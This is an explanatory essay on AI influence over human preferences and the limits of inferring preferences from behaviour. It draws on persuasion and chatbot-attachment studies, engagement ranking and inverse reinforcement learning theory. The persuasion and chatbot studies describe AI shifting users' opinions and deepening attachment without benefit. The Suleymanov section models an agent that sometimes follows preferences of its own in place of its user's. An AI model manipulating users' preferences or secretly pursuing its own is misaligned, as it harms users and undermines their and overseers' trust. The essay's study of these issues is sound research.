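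When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no effect on a new decision about giving. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but the study can't show what daily conversations would do. It also measured opinions about policy and gifts to charity, not what people wanted for their own lives.

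Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. The conversations had no detectable benefit for their mental health or social lives.

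People can therefore become more attached to something as they enjoy it less. This need not be a bad sign, since the excitement of a friendship also fades as the attachment deepens. But participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train chatbots on people's first impressions will overestimate how much users approve of warmth in the long run. Someone who trusts users' current preferences would have to treat the growing wish for company as a reason to provide more of it.

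Other experiments tested whether talking to an AI makes people want to do so again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

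This apparent shift towards AI seems to come mostly from people who became less likely to prefer an AI after talking to a stranger. Judging by the group sizes in the study, about 68% of those who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, as had about 62% of those who talked to a stranger. The share preferring an AI then rose by only about 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 points in the second. The strangers also turned out to be much less judgmental than people had expected, and learning this may explain much of the gap between the groups. The comparison is rough because the experiments had no group that talked to nobody, and the questions before and after the conversation differed slightly.

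A longer study by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, gives clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. In it, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Those assigned to personal topics became more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with people. Some of this could be learning too, since people in the shorter experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected. If so, their new preferences are better informed than their old ones. But people who get used to talking to a chatbot may also stop finding out what their friends would have said.

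### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers should manage how AI systems influence people's preferences, since they cannot prevent it. They start from three claims: preferences have several layers, they change over time, and interaction helps to create them. A system should then aim to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not set her momentary wants against her goals and values.
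- **Reflective endorsement.** She should not look back with regret on what it did.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment.** When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

They express bounded influence as a budget. At each time, developers compare the preferences they expect a user to have with those she would have had under some baseline, such as using the system very little. The gaps must add up to no more than the budget. Suppose a viewer would spend 60% of her time on long films without a recommender system, but with one this share falls to 58%, then 55%, then 50% over three weeks. If developers measure her preferences by these shares, the gaps are 2, 5 and 10 points, and their total of 17 would exceed a budget of 15.

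Adding up the gaps has an odd result, because a small but lasting change counts against the budget again every week. If a music app gets someone to like jazz 1 point more than she otherwise would, it uses 52 points in a year, even if she is delighted. Kanwal and Tran can reduce the problem by choosing a different baseline, and they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. But then the choice of baseline largely determines how much influence is too much.

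The limits work fairly well in Bob's case. Reflective endorsement would not protect him if he endorsed his conversion afterwards, but epistemic integrity would if the conspiracy theories were false. Someone who grows attached to a warm chatbot may have no false beliefs about it and no regrets, so she would have to rely on the other limits, and their protection depends on where developers set them. Kanwal and Tran leave the measures and thresholds open, and admit that their five limits are not the only reasonable ones. They also accept that limiting influence can harm people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, who may need help to change those preferences. They have not tested the proposal on real users.

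Carroll and colleagues argue against requiring AI systems to leave preferences alone, because influence is "neither bad nor avoidable." Whatever a recommender system puts at the top of the screen will affect what people come to like. People also seek out influence. A good teacher gets pupils to care about things they used to find dull, and Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people is often the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

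This is a good reply to a demand for complete neutrality, but it does not excuse any particular influence, since a company that must put something at the top of the screen can still choose what to put there. Influence is easiest to defend when a person requests it beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. If Bob hates running but asks the app to help him enjoy it, changing how he feels about running follows a preference he already has. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score what the system does and not which preferences a person would like to have.

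## Whether choices follow preferences, and whether preferences can be recovered from them

Bernheim's third premise is that people's preferences guide their choices, and that people choose in order to benefit themselves. Where this is false, a developer who infers preferences from behaviour, and welfare from preferences, can go wrong however much data she has. Even if Bob's preferences never changed, an app's record of everything he did might not reveal them.

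### Choosing what is worse for oneself

In a 1977 essay, Amartya Sen distinguished between sympathy and commitment as motives for action. Sympathy means that other people's suffering makes one's own life worse, so helping them also helps oneself. Commitment means knowingly choosing something that one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option. Suppose Ruth and Clare each give £100 to flood victims. Ruth had been lying awake thinking about the flood, and after giving the money she can sleep. Clare had been sleeping well, but she thinks that people who can spare £100 ought to give it, so she gives up a weekend away that she would have enjoyed.

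Ruth's and Clare's bank statements are identical, but only Ruth was trying to benefit herself. An economist could reply that Clare would have felt guilty if she had kept the money. Perhaps she would have, but if his only evidence of the guilt is the gift, then no gift could count against his view. He would learn more by asking each of them whether she would like to forget about the flood. If Ruth wants only relief, forgetting would serve her as well as giving, and would save her £100. Clare would see forgetting as a way of failing to do what she ought to do.

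### Choosing without deciding

Bernheim reports that several studies, starting with one by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in 2001, found that changing the default contribution rate in an American pension plan, for example from 0% to 3% of pay, strongly affects how much employees contribute. The effect is large compared with that of conventional policies such as taxes on capital income.

Suppose an employer raises the default contribution to its savings plan from 0% to 3% in June. Two similar workers, one who joined in May and one who joined in July, never fill in the form to change their contribution. The first saves nothing and the second saves 3%. Their contributions differ because of the default, so the difference isn't evidence that the second worker has a stronger preference for saving.

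Economists have proposed several explanations, with different implications for the premise. Workers may intend to change their contributions and keep putting it off, or they may never think about it. In both cases, their preferences do not guide what they save. But some may treat the default as a sensible target and come to want whatever it is. Their contributions then match their preferences, and the problem is that the employer's form helped create those preferences. Making everyone fill in the form would not be a neutral test because, as Bernheim points out, it may pressure people into a decision they would rather avoid.

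### What people click and what they say they want

People on social media act constantly but often with little thought. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking system showed people what they wanted to see. The system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

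In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the system would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked whether she wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the *political* tweets the system selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The system's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological one.

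Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics. Someone may spend ten minutes correcting a false claim about her local clinic because she thinks somebody should. The system counts her reply as engagement and shows her more false claims. But users may have told the researchers what they thought a reasonable person would want to see.

The researchers also selected the ten tweets each user rated highest out of about twenty. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply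 without this drop in opponents' tweets. So asking people what they want gives a different feed from watching what they click, but not necessarily one that is better for them or for anyone else. The experiment also ranked only these twenty or so tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### When impulse keeps people scrolling

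Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a model of how engagement and preference can separate. Their user has an impulsive "system 1" and a more considered "system 2", and every item on the platform has a value for each. Her visit goes like this:

1. She looks at an item.
2. If it appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next item automatically, whether or not system 2 would like to leave.
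3. If it does not, system 2 decides whether she stays.

They measure her welfare by system 2's values. Suppose she opens an app to see a friend's photograph, which is worth 4 by those values. Every later post lowers her welfare by 1, because she would rather be asleep, and she leaves as soon as a post fails to tempt her. If half of all posts are tempting, she sees two on average, and the visit is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If nine in ten are tempting, she sees ten on average, and the visit is worth 4 − 9 = −5.

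Suppose instead that each later post is worth 1 to her considered self, and she decides to stay for nine of them. She again sees ten posts, but this visit is worth 4 + 9 = 13. A company can't tell the two cases apart by the length of the visit. Even if it wanted to please its users, it could make its app worse for them because it took long visits as a sign of satisfaction.

Whether she comes back may be more informative, since a person who noticed that every visit left her worse off would have a reason to stop. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that uses people's returns in this way. But people also return out of habit, as Allcott and colleagues found in their phone experiment. Measuring welfare by system 2 is also a modelling choice. Someone who thinks we plan too much and enjoy too little could accept the rest of the model and measure welfare by system 1 instead.

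### Many preferences, one pattern of choice

Even if people always chose what they most preferred, their choices would fit more than one reward function. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell already acknowledged this problem in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning.

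Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of a person's scores, for instance, doesn't change which option is best. Other differences matter when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time half the time rather than walk, which is worth 4 to her. Arriving on time may be worth 10 to her and arriving late 0, or she may not care about punctuality and value the bus at 5 either way. Both explain her choice, because the bus is worth 5 on average in each case. But if the bus starts running on time only one day in five, it is worth 2 on the first explanation and still 5 on the second. An assistant that had settled on the wrong explanation would then give her bad advice about whether to walk.

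An observer could resolve this ambiguity by seeing what she does once the bus gets worse, but only because he assumes she chooses well. If he must also find out how well she chooses, more observation may not help.

Take the smoker who accepts 73% of the cigarettes people offer her. In the choice formula that chatbot developers use, β measures how closely choices follow scores, and the data determine only β multiplied by the gap between the scores. Here that product is about 1:

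| β | Score for accepting minus score for refusing | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers to smoke, and sometimes slips |
| 2 | 0.5 | She prefers to smoke by half as much, and follows her scores twice as closely |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers to refuse, and tends to do the opposite of what she prefers |

An assistant should offer her the same thing under either of the first two rows, and the opposite under the last. Watching her make other choices cannot rule out the last row, because changing the sign of β and of every score leaves the formula's probabilities the same for every menu she could face. It is hard to believe that anyone acts against her own preferences in everything she does, but much easier to believe that someone does so with cigarettes.

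### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and lapses. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π (pi) her complete pattern of behaviour, then *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly and can therefore predict everything she will do, but he still has to find *R*.

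They prove that for any pattern of behaviour π and any reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) that produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A robot that tries to serve someone on this basis can do very badly. Suppose it must bring her curry or soup, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it brings curry, she may lose 2 compared with getting soup, because the curry might be worth −1 and the soup 1. Tossing a coin limits her average loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind: whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

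Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour do very well:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
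- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants *not* to do what she does at every moment, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations adds only a line or two to a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences and biases would have to include many such details.

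They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. But they have another argument that does not need the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and, in any reasonable language, makes the program only slightly longer or shorter. So even if an observer had already found the true explanation of the smoker's behaviour, he would have no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer it to the reversed version.

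People nevertheless routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

### Three economists who agree about behaviour

In an example of Bernheim's, psychologists have discovered how the planner works, but this doesn't settle the matter. Norman and Norma, who both have doctorates in economics, and their daughter Felicity accept the same model of choice. In this model, a person considers only the options that score above some threshold on a measure *u*, and chooses whichever of these scores highest on another measure, *s*.

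Suppose the threshold is 5 and a diner faces this menu:

| Dish | *u* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 8 | 5 |
| Soup | 6 | 9 |
| Pasta | 3 | 10 |

The pasta falls below the threshold, and the soup has a higher *s* than the curry, so she takes the soup. All three economists predict this correctly.

Norman thinks *u* is how good a dish is for the diner and *s* is how much it catches her eye. On his view, she takes the most eye-catching dish that is good enough, and the curry would have been better for her. Norma thinks *s* is how good a dish is and *u* is how noticeable it is. On her view, the diner takes the best dish she notices, and would have been better off with the pasta, which Norman considers the worst dish on the menu. Felicity thinks *u* and *s* are two sets of preferences, which the diner struggles to reconcile.

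Observing more lunches could not settle the argument, since the three agree about every lunch. Self-reported well-being might settle it if it varied with *u* and was unrelated to *s*. But Bernheim expects it to be related to both, because attractive options tend to catch people's attention.

This problem differs from the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where the observer knows what a person does but not how she comes to do it. The three economists also know how she comes to do it, at least mathematically, but disagree about which part of the mathematics represents her good. A developer who trained a very accurate model of users would face the same question about which part of the model represents their good.

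### How wrong assumptions distort the answer

Developers have to assume something about how people choose, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before it leads to false conclusions about what people want. Skalse and Abate began a series of mathematical papers on this question with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

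The assumption that people always choose optimally does worst. Skalse and Abate show that it allows no error of any kind. The choice formula allows some error in β. If developers set β to 1 when the true value is 2, they will still rank a person's possible courses of action correctly. This holds only while β is positive, so it does not help with the smoker who acts against her preferences.

None of the standard models is robust to even a tiny error about how the world works. Suppose the commuter's bus is on time on 51% of days, but an observer believes the figure is 50%. He sees her take it although walking is worth 4 to her, and his program selects a reward function that gives −1,000 for arriving on time and 1,030 for arriving late. With his figure, the bus averages 15, which is more than 4, so the reward function fits her choice. With the true figure, the bus averages 0.51 × (−1,000) +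 0.49 × 1,030, or about −5. An assistant that used this reward function and knew how often the bus was on time would tell her to walk.

The commuter's choices are consistent with a strong desire to be late, however implausible that is, and an observer can rule it out only by assuming something about what commuters want. Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case over all possible reward functions. They show that developers have no guarantee that their errors will be small, but not that the errors will usually be large. A developer who considers only plausible reward functions may do much better.

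Inferring preferences is just as sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people discount the future. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily. The standard models also assume a constant discount rate, but psychologists have much evidence that people discount as Alice did when she passed the donut shop.

Small errors in the record of a person's behaviour can matter too. If someone takes tea 51 times out of 100 and coffee 49 times, a couple of mistaken entries would reverse the conclusion that they prefer tea. To prove that such errors can matter, Skalse and Abate rely on people who are nearly indifferent between everything, and they accept that such people are probably rare.

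Experiments give some support to the worry about mistaken models. Skalse and Abate report that Lawrence Chan and two colleagues tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong model could lead to large errors about the reward function, which shrank as the model improved. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that when observers were wrong about which options a person had, the results were catastrophic in some cases. If the café runs out of soup at noon each day, an observer who doesn't know this will conclude from a week of late lunches that the customer dislikes soup.

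### Whether an agent follows its user

When an AI agent books a journey or buys groceries for someone, its choices also leave a record. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when that record would show whose preferences the agent is carrying out. He assumes that the agent follows its user with probability α (alpha), and otherwise follows a different set of preferences that its training has given it. The probability that it takes option *x* from menu *S* is then:

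P(*x*, *S*) = α × *u*(*x*) / [sum of *u* over *S*] + (1 − α) × *v*(*x*) / [sum of *v* over *S*]

Here *u* and *v* are the user's and the agent's positive weights on the options, and an option with twice the weight is twice as likely to be chosen. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity of *u* and *v* its alignment.

Suppose a user gives a train weight 3, a coach weight 1 and a flight weight 1. Her agent's own weights are 1, 1 and 8, and it uses her weights 80% of the time and its own otherwise. If only the train and coach are available, it books the train with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 70%, and the coach with probability 30%. If a flight is also available, the probabilities are 50% for the train, 18% for the coach and 32% for the flight.

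Adding the flight raises the ratio of trains to coaches from about 2.3 to about 2.8. A chooser with a single set of weights would keep that ratio constant, whatever else was on offer. The ratio rises because the agent nearly always books the flight when it follows its own weights. Most of its remaining train and coach bookings are therefore ones where it followed the user, who likes trains three times as much as coaches. Suleymanov proves that an analyst who sees such a shift, and also has the user's own choices for comparison, can calculate α and both sets of weights.

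If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, he also can't tell which preferences are the user's without a further assumption. An agent that follows a train-loving user 80% of the time and otherwise favours flights makes the same bookings as one that follows a flight-loving user 20% of the time and otherwise favours trains. With at least four options, the analyst can nearly always recover the two sets of weights, and so how far apart they are. To work out which set is the user's, he could assume, for instance, that the agent follows her more than half the time.

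An agent whose choices always match its user's is harder to assess than one whose choices sometimes differ, because it may share her preferences or may have very different ones and always defer to her. A drop in its compliance matters little if it shares her preferences, but even a small drop could do her great harm if it has been deferring despite having different ones.

The test also depends on the user being consistent. Ben switched from salad to a sandwich when soup appeared on the menu, so his ratio of salads to sandwiches depends on what else is available. If his agent copied him faithfully, an analyst using this model would wrongly attribute the shift in the ratio to hidden preferences in the agent. Suleymanov notes that in a laboratory the analyst can avoid this by inventing a consistent user for the agent to serve. This is a good test of the agent, but it does not show how the agent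 will treat Ben. Since *u* comes from the user's choices, an agent that passed the test perfectly could still buy cigarettes for someone who wishes she could quit.

### What more assumptions and more data can add

The inference may still be possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. Assuming that β is positive rules out the smoker's mirror image. That is reasonable for lunches, because people who order what they dislike soon stop, but much less reasonable for cigarettes. A developer can therefore make this assumption for some kinds of choice and look for other evidence about the rest.

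A program could also learn how people err by studying tasks whose goal is known. Nearly all chess players want to win, so their losing moves show how they make mistakes, and the program could then allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning people's errors and their reward functions in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in a bar as in a chess game.

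Varying the circumstances helps to separate explanations that predict the same choice in one setting but different choices in another, as in the example of the less punctual bus. Varying the frame shows how much the presentation affects a choice. Voters, for example, tend to favour candidates near the top of a ballot. Bernheim suggests presenting two options on a screen and adjusting their positions until neither has an advantage. Choices made with that layout would tell us more about what people think of the options. But varying the frame does not always show which choice to trust. If Norman orders a salad for next week just after eating, but a sandwich when he is hungry, we learn that hunger affects his order but still don't know which lunch is better for him.

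Questions and other kinds of evidence can sometimes settle what choices cannot. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she has passed. This doesn't show whether she is underconfident, because nobody knows her true chance of passing, and how much she wants the money may depend on whether she has passed. The economist asks her what share of her science tests she has passed in the last three years. She says 70%, but the correct figure is 90%. When he reminds her of this, she will pay up to $80. If he can find no other fact that she has got wrong, he can take $80 as the ticket's value to her and conclude that turning it down at $70 would have cost her $10. He needs no theory of how her memory works, but he must assume that the reminder corrected her belief and did not simply encourage her to bet.

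Asking Clare and Ruth could also distinguish their gifts, if they answered honestly, but a question would be less useful to the three economists. Tracking the diner's eyes might show that she looks longest at the dishes with the highest *s*. That would support Norman, but Norma could reply that people look longest at what they like best.

Sometimes narrowing the possibilities is enough, even if the right one remains unknown. In the pension study by Bernheim and his colleagues, for example, the best default depended little on why workers keep the default. An AI agent could likewise look for actions that are acceptable under every reward function it still considers possible, and Skalse and Abate recommend work on cautious methods of this kind. But the method needs some initial assumptions. If the agent cannot rule out either a reward function or its exact opposite, the method cannot help it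 choose, because whatever is best under one is worst under the other.
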